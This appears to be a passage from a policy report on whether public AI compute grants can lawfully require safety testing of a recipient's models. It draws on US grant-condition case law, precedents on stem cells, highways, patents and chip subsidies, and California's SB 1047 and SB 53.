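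The government argued that it would enforce the condition only against real violations of Title VI. The judges answered that they had to consider the power the agencies claimed, not how gently the agencies planned to use it. An AI agency would therefore struggle to defend a condition on all of a company's models by promising to test only the dangerous ones, and would do better to write that limit into the condition.

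The majority did not discuss the definition that Congress added to Title VI in 1988. That definition, *42 USC 2000d4a*, uses the same list as Title IX, so aid to one part of a university subjects all its operations to Title VI. For a city, it covers all the operations of a department that receives aid. A housing department with one federal grant must therefore follow Title VI in its other projects too, even though the court wrote that nothing in Title VI's text reaches a recipient's other activities. The decision is strongest as applied to departments that receive no federal aid, and a later court might limit it to them.

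The housing department defended some of its other conditions with a catch-all clause. Congress had listed seven duties for recipients of homelessness grants, such as reporting on progress, and let the department add terms to run the programme in "an effective and efficient manner". The department used this clause to forbid recipients from spending the money to promote "gender ideology" or abortion. The Ninth Circuit read the clause as covering only terms that were similar to the seven duties and related to ending homelessness. Bumatay thought the clause was broad enough to allow these bans, because money spent on other causes does not go towards housing people.

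Many laws that create grants contain a similar catch-all clause, and an agency running a public compute programme might try to base a testing condition on one. It could argue that testing models trained on public compute helps the programme produce safe and reliable research. That argument is much harder to make for models the recipient trained privately. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a developer-level condition needs clearer support from Congress, and an agency without it should expect a successful challenge.

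If Congress wrote the condition itself, this objection would disappear. Congress could define "recipient" to include the whole company, as it did for colleges in 1988, or tell an agency to test every model above a threshold. It could also state that the compute programme exists partly to reduce risks from advanced AI. That would help meet another limit, set out in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987): a condition should relate to the federal interest in the funded programme. In that case the Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, because young people who drank might drive.

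Putting the testing condition in a statute would not remove the First Amendment problem. Congress enacted both the recruitment condition that the Court upheld in *FAIR* and the requirement that funding recipients oppose prostitution, which the Court struck down seven years later. Both conditions reached beyond a single funded project, but only the second required recipients to adopt a particular view. A law that gave testers access and left companies free to dispute the results would resemble the condition in *FAIR*.

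### Clear notice

Congress must also state the conditions of a grant clearly. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), which concerned a state's duties to people with disabilities, the Supreme Court compared federal grants to contracts and reasoned that a state can accept a condition only if it knows about it. The Court has since applied the comparison to private recipients, including a physiotherapy company in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022).

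An unclear condition in *County of King* required local governments to check people's immigration status through a federal database called SAVE or an "equivalent" that the government approved. At the hearing, the government acknowledged that whether another system qualified would probably depend on future approval. The Ninth Circuit held that recipients could not knowingly accept a duty whose content was still undecided. It also found that Congress had never authorised the housing department to require SAVE.

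A condition that reads "The recipient shall submit its models for such testing as the agency may require" has the same fault. A company reading it cannot tell whether "models" includes unfinished versions, whether "its" includes a subsidiary's models, or whether safeguards must be removed before the tests. The agency should settle these points in the condition before the company accepts the award. It can still allow for new kinds of test, for example by listing the dangers that testers may examine and giving recipients a right to leave before a major change takes effect.

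The Ninth Circuit also criticised the departments for adding heavy requirements long after they had awarded the grants, when some recipients had already spent millions of dollars in reliance on the awards. The University of Bristol's terms for Isambard-AI let it change the conditions while a user is still working on the machine. A US agency that did the same to add company-wide testing would take a much larger legal risk than one that announced the duty in its call for applications.

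Agencies may also find it harder to threaten recipients with liability for false statements. The Ninth Circuit blocked the term that declared compliance "material", because the False Claims Act already defined that word and an agency could not substitute its own definition. A company that lied about its models to obtain public compute could still be liable, but the government would have to prove that the lie mattered to its decision. The ruling is preliminary and does not bind courts outside the western states, but it makes the biosafety certification a less secure template for AI than it seemed in 2025.

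### Limits in the UK and the EU

The UK and the EU have no direct equivalent of the American doctrine, and their courts would be more likely to ask whether a condition is proportionate. A British public body must act within its legal powers and for the purposes Parliament intended, and it must respect the rights to expression and property under the Human Rights Act 1998. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 also requires subsidies to be proportionate to their policy aim, though it mainly concerns their effects on competition. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to run a business but allows proportionate limits that have a basis in law. EU procurement law is stricter, because contract conditions must relate to what the public body is buying and may not dictate a supplier's general corporate policy. This would hinder developer-level testing when a government buys an AI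 service, but it does not apply in the same way when a government gives a company computing power. A European compute programme would therefore have more room to ask for tests of a recipient's other models if it could show why it needed them.

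## How funders have handled split projects and corporate groups

A condition on funding can lose much of its effect if recipients divide their work, even when the funder has clear legal power to impose it. A laboratory can run one experiment with public money and the next with a donor's. A state can pay for part of a road itself, or a company can apply for a subsidy through a subsidiary. US agencies, courts and Congress have dealt with all three situations outside AI, and their solutions differ in cost and in how easily recipients can get around them.

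### Embryonic stem cells: separate accounts, equipment and buildings

On 9 August 2001, President Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on existing cell lines, which are cultures that keep dividing indefinitely. Making a new line destroys an embryo, and Bush did not want to give scientists a reason to destroy more. Under NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001), a line qualified only if someone had begun deriving it before the president's announcement at 9 p.m. that evening. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on newer lines.

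NIH registered 78 human embryonic stem cell lines as eligible for federal funding, but only 21 were available to researchers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Scientists complained that these lines died easily and were genetically unrepresentative. Many wanted to use private money to study newer lines in laboratories that ran mainly on federal grants.

The policy kept public money out of certain work, whereas a testing condition adds a duty to work the public supports. In both cases, a recipient has to show which of its work is private.

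At first nobody knew how much separation the government wanted. Brickley (2002) reported in *US stem cell rules clarified* that lawyers feared an institution could lose all its federal funding if any of that money supported research on ineligible lines. There was some precedent for strict separation. A 1996 ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos had kept James Thomson, who first isolated human embryonic stem cells, from doing that work in his NIH-supported laboratory, according to MIT Technology Review. After the 2001 announcement, some researchers set up separate, privately funded laboratories.

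In March 2002 NIH told them this was unnecessary. CBS News' *White House Clarifies Stem Cell Rules* describes the decision as little noticed at the time. Under NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a scientist could even derive a new line in a university laboratory that also did federal work, on two conditions:

- The scientist charged every direct cost of the new line to a non-federal source. This included staff time, equipment, supplies and travel to a conference to present the results.
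- The university kept the related overheads, such as its costs for the building and administration, out of the rates it charged on federal grants.

Some universities relied almost entirely on accounting. California Healthline's *Federal Funding Rules Complicate Stem Cell Research* reports that the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) divided costs by the time researchers spent on approved and unapproved stem-cell lines. Inside Higher Ed reported in 2006 that the University of Minnesota subtracted even the cost of lighting the areas where stem-cell work took place. Minnesota had to duplicate little equipment because many of its stem-cell researchers had recently arrived and their equipment was new.

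Established laboratories had a harder time because accounting could divide future bills but not change who had paid for the equipment they already owned. Harvard researchers put red stickers on equipment they could use for ineligible stem cell lines, down to the staplers. Discover's *Science That the Government Doesn't Want to Exist* describes a laboratory where even the wastebaskets and boxes of gloves had labels.

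The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) rebuilt a laboratory it had originally financed with federal grants. Scientists elsewhere in the building were to use federal money for nearly identical experiments on approved stem-cell lines. Patient Care reported in July 2006 that the two groups could not share equipment, supplies or graduate students. The director of UCSF's stem-cell institute called the rebuilding "a huge financial burden".

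There seems to be no audited total of these costs. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, UCSF raised $11 million for its privately funded programme and Stanford raised $12 million, but those sums paid for research as well as separation. Scientists quoted in BioSpace's *Stem Cell Sticker Shock* said they were wasting millions of dollars on duplicate equipment. They disliked the policy and had reason to emphasise its costs, but the duplication is well documented.

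Separation also took scientists' time. Kevin Eggan of Harvard told the Mail & Guardian that he had spent three years sorting out the arrangements and still spent at least a third of his time keeping accounts and equipment apart. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work on embryonic stem cells. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* lists fundraising and the need for a separate laboratory, staff and supplies among the burdens on scientists like him.

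Many institutions did more than NIH asked, probably because they had so much to lose. Universities got nearly two-thirds of their research budgets from the federal government, and a breach could bring civil or criminal penalties. According to California Healthline's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, an NIH spokesman said the agency would help researchers who mixed funds by mistake to correct the error and repay what they owed. This suggests that institutions may have feared an audit more than they needed to.

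Despite the cost, separation allowed the private research to go ahead. Harvard scientists created new stem cell lines and shared them with other researchers at three times the rate of the federally funded National Stem Cell Bank, according to Patient Care. The US share of published papers using human embryonic stem cells fell from about a third in 2002 to a quarter in 2004, but US output grew from about three papers to 19 as the total rose from 10 to 77. Separation alone can't explain the falling share, since the policy also limited the field's funding.

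President Obama lifted the 2001 restriction on 9 March 2009, but researchers must still keep some work separate from federally funded research. The University of Michigan's *Guidance for Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells Ineligible for Federal Funding* requires researchers who derive new lines, or use lines NIH has not registered, to pay staff from non-federal sources and label their equipment. The University of Washington's *Human embryo and human embryonic stem cell line (hESC) research* guidelines also call for facilities paid for with non-federal money, which is more than NIH required in 2002.

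A public compute programme that lets recipients keep some models outside its testing condition should define separation before the first award. NIH took almost eight months to do so, and by then some researchers had built laboratories they did not need. The programme would also have to decide whether separate bills are enough, because bills show who paid for an experiment but not whether a scientist learned a technique in the federal laboratory and used it in the private one. AI engineers can take code and know-how from one project to another just as easily.

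### Highways: when several stretches count as one road

In the 1960s, Texas planned an expressway from San Antonio's airport to the city centre, with the federal government paying half the construction cost. The route crossed the Brackenridge-Olmos Parklands, which contain the city's zoo, two golf courses and a sunken garden. The road would have taken between 116 and 250 acres.

Two federal laws were obstacles. Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act allowed the Secretary of Transportation to approve a project that used public parkland only if there was no "feasible and prudent alternative" and the plans did everything possible to limit the harm. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required federal agencies to write a detailed environmental statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment.

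In August 1970 Secretary John Volpe tried to compromise by treating the road as three segments. He authorised construction of the two ends, north and south of the park, while a consultant studied alternatives for the middle. Nobody had done the environmental work for the ends, and the government argued that none was necessary because those segments took no parkland.

In *San Antonio Conservation Society v. Texas Highway Department* (1971), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, held that Section 4(f) applied to a "project" and did not let the Secretary break one into segments. Until the split, everyone had treated the expressway as a single project. It had one name, Texas had held one public hearing on it, and officials had presented it to Washington as a whole. Building the ends up to the edge of the park would also make a route through it inevitable, or at least leave few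 alternatives. The judges did not need to find that Secretary Volpe had acted in bad faith.

Texas then offered to build the road entirely with its own money. Its lawyers admitted that the state would use the federal funds for other projects, so it would have received the same amount of aid while escaping the environmental duties. The court refused to let Texas escape them "by a mere change in bookkeeping". The expressway had become a federal project when Volpe authorised federal participation, even though the federal government had not yet paid any money towards it. Texas had sought that approval and had begun building in reliance on it.

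Judge Clark disagreed with this part of the decision. Clark thought Texas had made something closer to a proposal than a binding commitment, and that if the state gave up all federal money for the road, a court had no fair basis for stopping it from finishing the work. Clark also saw nothing improper in Texas claiming aid for other roads, because the state had enough tax revenue to qualify for its full allocation every year.

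Congress settled the dispute in 1973 with a law that ended the expressway's federal status. Texas repaid the federal aid it had received for the road, and the money went back into the highway programme for states to use on other projects. The Fifth Circuit held in its second *San Antonio* decision, *San Antonio Conservation Society v. Texas Highway Department* (1974), that the road no longer had to meet the federal environmental requirements. Texas had needed an act of Congress to get much the same exchange it proposed in 1971.

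The road's opponents still argued that it was part of a larger federal network, since nearly every vehicle on it would enter or leave by a federally aided highway. The court replied that the expressway had "independent utility" because it would be worth building just to link the city centre with the airport and relieve local traffic. A connection could not be enough to make two roads a single project, since almost every road in the country connects with a federally aided one.

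Other courts let states pay for part of a longer route. In Connecticut, a judge allowed the state to fund one segment of a mostly federal highway without an environmental statement, and the Second Circuit upheld the decision in *Citizens for Balanced Environment and Transportation v. Volpe*. The federal government had spent less than $50,000 on early planning for the segment and had paid for a bridge spur where it met an interstate. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, neither contribution made the segment federal.

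A Vermont judge blocked a stretch of Route 7 between Bennington and Manchester until officials had studied the whole corridor from Burlington to Norwalk, Connecticut. The Second Circuit overturned the requirement to study the whole corridor in 1976.

States can also stay eligible for federal aid without accepting federal duties. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Save Barton Creek Ass'n v. Federal Highway Admin* (1992) describes two Austin highways that state authorities had built to standards that kept them eligible for federal funding. The Fifth Circuit held that this did not make the highways federal actions, because no federal agency had authorised, supervised or controlled the work.

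Courts in these cases relied on four main tests:

1. **Common plan.** Did the applicant present the parts as one project, for example in one hearing or one request for aid?
2. **Forced choice.** Would building one part largely decide what happens to the rest?
3. **Independent utility.** Would the part be worth building if nobody built the others?
4. **Federal commitment.** Has a federal agency approved or taken control of the part, even if it has not yet paid?

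Federal highway regulations now use similar criteria to decide how much road an environmental study must cover. A project must have logical end points, be worth its cost even if no other roads are improved, and leave open the alternatives for other reasonably foreseeable roads.

The tests can conflict. If a state plans two roads together and each would be useful without the other, the roads share a common plan but also have independent utility. The outcome then depends on which test the judges think matters more. Someone writing an aggregation rule for AI could reduce such disputes by ranking the tests in advance. They could also make the condition apply from the date a recipient accepts its award, so that a company could not use the award's approval to raise investment and then drop out just before testing began.

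### Inventions: attaching a duty to what the work produces

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal research money. Executive orders later extended this to larger companies, with some exceptions. In return, the recipient must tell the funding agency about each invention and give the government a free licence to use it. In limited circumstances, the agency can require the owner to license the invention to someone else. These duties cover only inventions "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" in federally funded work, which the law calls subject inventions.

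An inventor conceives an invention by forming a complete idea of it, and actually reduces it to practice by building it or carrying it out and showing that it works. The duties apply if either the conception or the first actual reduction to practice happens in a federally funded project. They therefore cover a battery that a company designs with its own money but first gets to work in the funded project, as well as one that it conceives in the project and builds later at its own expense. Filing a patent application before the project begins does not avoid the duties, because a description on paper is not an actual reduction to practice.

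Many research projects have several funders, so the government needed a rule for mixed work. The current rule, *§ 401.1 Scope* in the eCFR (a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations), depends more on what the researchers did than on whose money they spent. If a company adds money to speed up a government project, inventions made in performing that project are still subject inventions. Keeping the two funds in separate accounts does not determine whether an invention is a subject invention. NIH took almost the opposite approach to stem cells, where careful accounting was enough to make an experiment private.

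A company can still pay for a separate project on a closely related subject. The duties do not apply to inventions from that project if it falls outside the "planned and committed activities" of the government's project and does not interfere with them. In the regulation's example, the government pays for basic science and a company pays to turn the new knowledge into usable technology. The two projects may overlap in time, and the company's researchers may use the government project's findings.

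The table applies the rules to six situations.

| Situation | Do the Bayh-Dole duties apply? |
|---|---|
| The idea came from private work, but the first working version came from a federal project | Yes |
| The idea came from a federal project, and the first working version came from private work | Yes |
| A company adds money to a federal project, which then produces an invention | Yes, even with separate accounts |
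| A company pays for a separate project that applies the federal project's findings | No, if it meets the conditions on related work |
| Researchers use an instrument from an old federal grant in a later project with only private money | No, if this does not interfere with the federal project or add to its costs |
| A company makes an invention at a government-owned research facility, with no federal research grant or contract | No |

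The last row matters most for public compute. The regulation excludes arrangements that only let someone use a government-owned research facility and get normal technical help there, whether or not the user pays. The Federal Register (1985) justifies this on the grounds that the government assists such work by providing facilities but does not fund it directly. If the government also supports the research through a grant or contract, the usual duties apply.

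Free time on a federal supercomputer would therefore not normally make an invention subject to Bayh-Dole. Copying the Act's trigger into a testing condition could accidentally exempt models trained on the government's own machines, so the condition should state that computing time counts as support.

The Act is the closest precedent for lineage scope because its duty still applies to a result after the project ends. But the regulation does not extend that duty to inventions that only draw on knowledge from funded work, on the grounds that most inventions rest on many earlier research efforts. An AI rule could similarly cover later models that use a funded model's weights or outputs and exclude those that benefit only from lessons its engineers learned. Weights and outputs are easier to trace than ideas if the developer keeps records of what went into each model.

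Tracing depends heavily on honest reporting, and recipients have often reported badly. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed patents issued in 1997 and an inspector general's draft report on 12 large recipients of NIH money. It found that the databases of the government's licences were inaccurate and incomplete, and that some inventions were missing from them. Nobody can reliably count unreported inventions, because an agency would have to find them first.

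Some failures to report a federal connection are probably mistakes. A scientist with three grants and a company sponsor may not know which project produced an idea, and the university's patent office may not ask. But an owner also has a reason to leave out the connection, since it gives the government rights that could make the patent less attractive to a buyer or licensee. If an agency suspects that an invention claimed as private work belongs to a project it funded, it can challenge the claim, and the recipient can appeal.

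An agency can also take ownership of an invention that a recipient fails to disclose properly. The Army took ownership of part of a protective mask design from Campbell Plastics, a small company developing the mask for it, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2004. The company had given the Army some technical details in progress reports, but had not disclosed the invention on the form its contract required. Losing ownership is a serious penalty, but an agency can impose it only if it learns of the invention.

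### Chip subsidies: restricting the whole corporate group

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build semiconductor factories in the United States. Congress worried that recipients might also expand in China, so it restricted what they could do with their own money abroad. A subsidy for a factory in Ohio can leave a company with more to spend on one in Nanjing. In *Grove City*, the Supreme Court had rejected similar reasoning as a basis for extending a college's duties, but Congress wrote the wider restriction into the CHIPS Act itself.

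Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, a recipient must agree that, for ten years from the date of the award, it will not make any significant transaction that materially expands chip manufacturing in China or another "foreign country of concern". That term also covers Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, any new chip factory counts as a material expansion, and so does adding production space that raises an existing factory's capacity by more than 5%.

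There are exceptions for older chips, known as legacy semiconductors. An existing factory that makes them can expand by up to 10% over the ten years, and a company can build a new legacy factory if it mainly serves the local market. The US chip industry's trade body, the SIA, had argued in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) that Congress had exempted existing legacy factories outright. Officials kept the 10% limit but changed the rule so that only capacity from new physical space counted towards it.

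The CHIPS Act restriction covers the recipient and every member of its "affiliated group", a term from US tax law for a chain of companies under a common parent, generally linked by ownership of at least 80% of the shares or voting power. Tax law normally leaves foreign companies out of these groups, but the CHIPS Act includes them because a recipient could otherwise build the restricted factory in China through a Chinese subsidiary. The restriction reaches much further than the civil-rights rule, which for most companies covers only the facility that receives the aid.

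A recipient must tell the Secretary about any planned expansion by the group in these countries. The Secretary then has 90 days to decide whether the expansion would break the agreement. If it would, the recipient has 45 days to prove that it has stopped or abandoned the plan. If the recipient doesn't, the Secretary must recover the full subsidy, however small the expansion, unless the two sides agree on measures to reduce the security risk.

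A related restriction bars a recipient from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", such as a company controlled by the Chinese government, or licensing technology to one, if the research or technology raises national security concerns. Congress did not mention the affiliated group in this part of the law. Officials first proposed a single definition of "affiliate" for both restrictions, set at 50% ownership, but companies objected that it did not match the statute.

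NIST's final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), dropped that definition but still covers the rest of a corporate group. It explains that a company could otherwise have a subsidiary take the award while the parent, or another subsidiary, did the forbidden research. The rule therefore adds the term "related entity", meaning any company that controls the recipient, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. If a related entity does research or licensing that the recipient could not, the Secretary can ask for changes or recover some or all of the money.

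A company can meet one definition but not the other. Suppose a recipient owns 60% of a company and controls it. That company is a related entity, so the recipient could lose its subsidy because of the company's joint research. But the company is outside the affiliated group, because 60% is below the 80% threshold. The recipient would therefore not normally be responsible if the company built a factory in China. The expansion rule could still apply if the recipient took part in the deal, or if other legal principles let officials treat the two companies as one.

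A company counts as a foreign entity of concern if the Chinese government holds at least 25% of its shares, votes or board seats. The final rule adds together the holdings of Chinese state-owned investors, so that several of them can't stay below that level by each buying 10%. One commenter warned that China could still create small research bodies that only looked independent, and that tracking them would take more staff.

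Existing work needed different treatment because companies already had factories and research partners in China. Each recipient's agreement lists those factories and their capacity, and any joint research or licensing the company may continue. Without such a list, a recipient could start a new project and claim it had begun before the rule. A public compute programme could similarly ask an applicant to list its existing models, including those of its affiliates, at the start.

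Intel's experience suggests that group-wide conditions can last longer than project conditions. The company signed its funding agreement in November 2024. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake in it and released it from many of the terms, including project milestones, most workforce requirements and a duty to share some of the projects' profits. But the amended agreement in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) keeps the limits on foreign expansion, joint research and licensing, and Intel could have to repay some or all of the awards if it breaches them.

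The government had negotiated away most of the limits, but the CHIPS Act itself required the ones that survived. In a separate statement that month, Intel announced that the "claw-back and profit-sharing provisions" on its earlier $2.2 billion grant would end. If Intel breaks the remaining rules, it could still have to repay about $7.9 billion, which includes that grant and the $5.7 billion it received under the August deal.

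The threat of repayment would be weaker for public compute. Canada's fund has committed an average of about C$1.3 million to each firm, which a large developer could easily return. Breaches would also be harder for a government to detect, because a company can train a private AI model without anyone outside knowing, while a forbidden chip factory takes years to build and needs specialised equipment from a few suppliers.

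### Sorting the remedies

The four cases offer different remedies, which a funder can combine.

| Remedy | Main example | What it settles | What officials have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation standard | Stem cells | When a recipient can treat work as private | Bills, staff time, equipment and overheads |
| Aggregation rule | Highways | When separate pieces of work count as one | Plans, applications and whether each piece is useful alone |
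| Tracing to outputs | Inventions | Which results carry the duty | What researchers made, when and in which project |
| Naming affiliates | Chip subsidies | Which companies' actions count | Ownership and control |

A separation standard suits a recipient that is willing to pay to keep most of its work free of the funder's conditions. The recipient bears most of the cost, which can be hardest on small organisations and on those whose older equipment came from public grants. The standard determines only whether a project is private when it begins, so officials also need a tracing rule for cases where a company later adds a publicly trained model to that project.

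Aggregation rules are better at stopping recipients from deliberately splitting a project, but they can lead to long disputes. Opponents of the San Antonio expressway sued in December 1967 and were still in court in 1974. By the time a court decided whether two AI training runs belonged together, the developer might have released several newer models. A testing condition could avoid some of the delay by treating related runs as one project unless the recipient shows, before training starts, that they are independent. The recipient, which has the relevant information, would then have a reason to provide it early.

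Tracing limits the duty to what public support helped to create, so that duty is easier to justify than one covering everything the recipient does. Tracing takes little work when outputs are few and clearly recorded. For AI models, it would need a register of the earlier models used to build each new one, with a penalty for omissions. The patent system has such a penalty but has had trouble keeping complete records.

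Of the four approaches, only naming affiliates covers a parent company that applies through a small subsidiary. An 80% ownership test is simple to apply, but a group can avoid it by selling slightly more than 20% of a company. A control test is harder to avoid, though officials may have to examine voting agreements and board seats. Neither test determines which models need safety testing, so a condition would have to specify them separately.

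The CHIPS rules also let the government recover a subsidiary's award if its parent company does something forbidden, even if the parent has signed nothing. A compute programme could likewise require repayment when a recipient's parent refuses to submit a covered model. But a parent that valued secrecy more than the award could pay, and the government would still not get to test the model.

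## AI safety rules: from covered models to covered developers

California's legislature has passed two bills on the safety of advanced AI models. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to any developer whose model exceeded a threshold of training operations and cost. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, keeps a threshold for models but puts its heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have large revenues.

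Both bills regulate developers whether or not they have received anything from the state. A testing condition binds only those who accept public compute, but whoever drafts it must also decide which models or companies are advanced enough to be covered. Both bills also included plans for a public computing cluster, so legislators had a chance to make testing a condition of using it.

### SB 1047: a threshold for each model

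Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), most of a developer's duties concerned a "covered model". Until 2027 a model could qualify in two ways:

- The developer trained it with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $100 million.
- The developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

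Developers would have estimated both costs from average market prices for cloud computing. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the thresholds for the number of operations, but the $100 million and $10 million cost floors would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation.

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024), the May 2024 text had a different second test, which also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. That test would have covered more models in later years, possibly too many, as developers learned to do more with less computing power. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced it with the $100 million floor. Coverage would then have narrowed as computing became cheaper, possibly leaving out too many models.

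SB 1047 also extended some duties to "derivatives" of a covered model. These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning, for instance by removing safeguards. The text seems to include fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a company could have spent $1 million teaching a covered model to write malicious code without creating a derivative. A model distilled from a covered model would not have been a derivative either, because it is not a copy. SB 1047 was therefore narrower than lineage scope, which follows a model's outputs as well as its weights.

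Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The state's Attorney General could have read the audit report and the full protocol, but the bill gave no state body the right to test the model.

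Some penalties also depended on the model. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

Affiliates mattered only when a court was deciding who should pay. The court had to make affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to limit or avoid liability, and that structure would undermine the penalties. The control test in the chip-subsidy rules is easier to apply because officials do not have to prove why a group set up a subsidiary.

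Newsom's veto message warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

### SB 53: one threshold for models and another for developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds its scope from four definitions:

- A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.
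- A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to train one, and has used or intends to use that much computing power to do it.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.
- An "affiliate" is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries.

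Every frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a short report stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year. In its release reports, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, which can include unreleased models. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but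 the penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not give the government the right to test models. It requires a large developer's framework to describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks, but it does not require the developer to use them. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, describes the law's requirements as disclosure and transparency obligations.

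SB 53 also applies less to the developer as a whole than its revenue test suggests. The framework has to cover only the company's frontier models, so a large developer has no duties under it for a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. The rules protecting employees who report dangers are broader, covering catastrophic risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes. The legislature was apparently willing to cover all of a company's models when the duty was only to let employees speak freely.

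The law counts affiliates only when adding up a developer's revenue. If a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a frontier model and its parent company earns $2 billion, the start-up has the heavier duties. The law does not cover the parent's own models unless the parent is also a frontier developer. The law firm Steptoe warns in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors, though under the statute's wording that would depend on whether the investor had control. A federal discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), also links companies by control, including control through an intermediary.

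The table compares the two texts, using SB 1047's thresholds for the period before 2027. Each developer has trained only the model described.

| Developer and model | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion in revenue; trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for $220 million | Covered | Heavier duties |
| $50 million in revenue; the same model | Covered | Lighter duties |
| $50 million in revenue and a parent with $2 billion; the same model | Covered | Heavier duties |
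| $2 billion in revenue; 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for only $60 million | Not covered | Heavier duties |
| $2 billion in revenue; 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Not covered | No duties |
| $50 million in revenue; another company's frontier model, fine-tuned with 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Not covered, read literally | Probably no duties |

The last row describes what a small team might well do on a public cluster. SB 53 counts the original training run towards the model's total, so the modified model is arguably still a frontier model. But the team is not a frontier developer, because it itself used far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

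The legislature recognised that the law's scope might prove too narrow. In its findings, it says the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria would also be useful for a testing condition.

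### CalCompute has no testing condition

SB 1047 and SB 53 describe CalCompute, the planned public cluster, in nearly identical terms. Each sets up a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, which would preferably be established within the University of California. The cluster must promote AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", at a minimum by fostering research that benefits the public and widening access to computing.

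Neither text makes testing a condition of using CalCompute or connects the cluster to the safety duties elsewhere in the bill. A company that trained a model on CalCompute would have no more obligations than if it had rented commercial chips. SB 1047 required operators of very large clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, but it defined an operator as a person or nongovernmental organisation, so a state-run cluster would probably have been exempt.

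The consortium could still propose a testing condition. SB 53 requires it to recommend "parameters for use" and a process for choosing which users and projects to support, and a duty to submit models for testing would fit under either. Its members will include four from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and four technical experts. The law reserves no seat for a body that tests models.

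CalCompute may also take a long time to set up. The CalCompute part of SB 53 has no effect until the legislature funds it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said in May 2026 that the consortium could not form without that funding. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027.

### The argument for covering companies

In July 2025, between the two California bills, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper, and Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than medicine. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it ships because its maker changes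 a procedure, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators often supervise the whole bank. They argue that a deployed AI model likewise needs continuous monitoring and can become unsafe if its developer's security fails.

Much of the paper explains why the number of training operations is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason through a question before answering. It did better in mathematics and programming than models that relied mainly on large-scale pretraining. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in both mathematics and programming. Such models also improve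 when they get more time to think, which doesn't add to the number of training operations.

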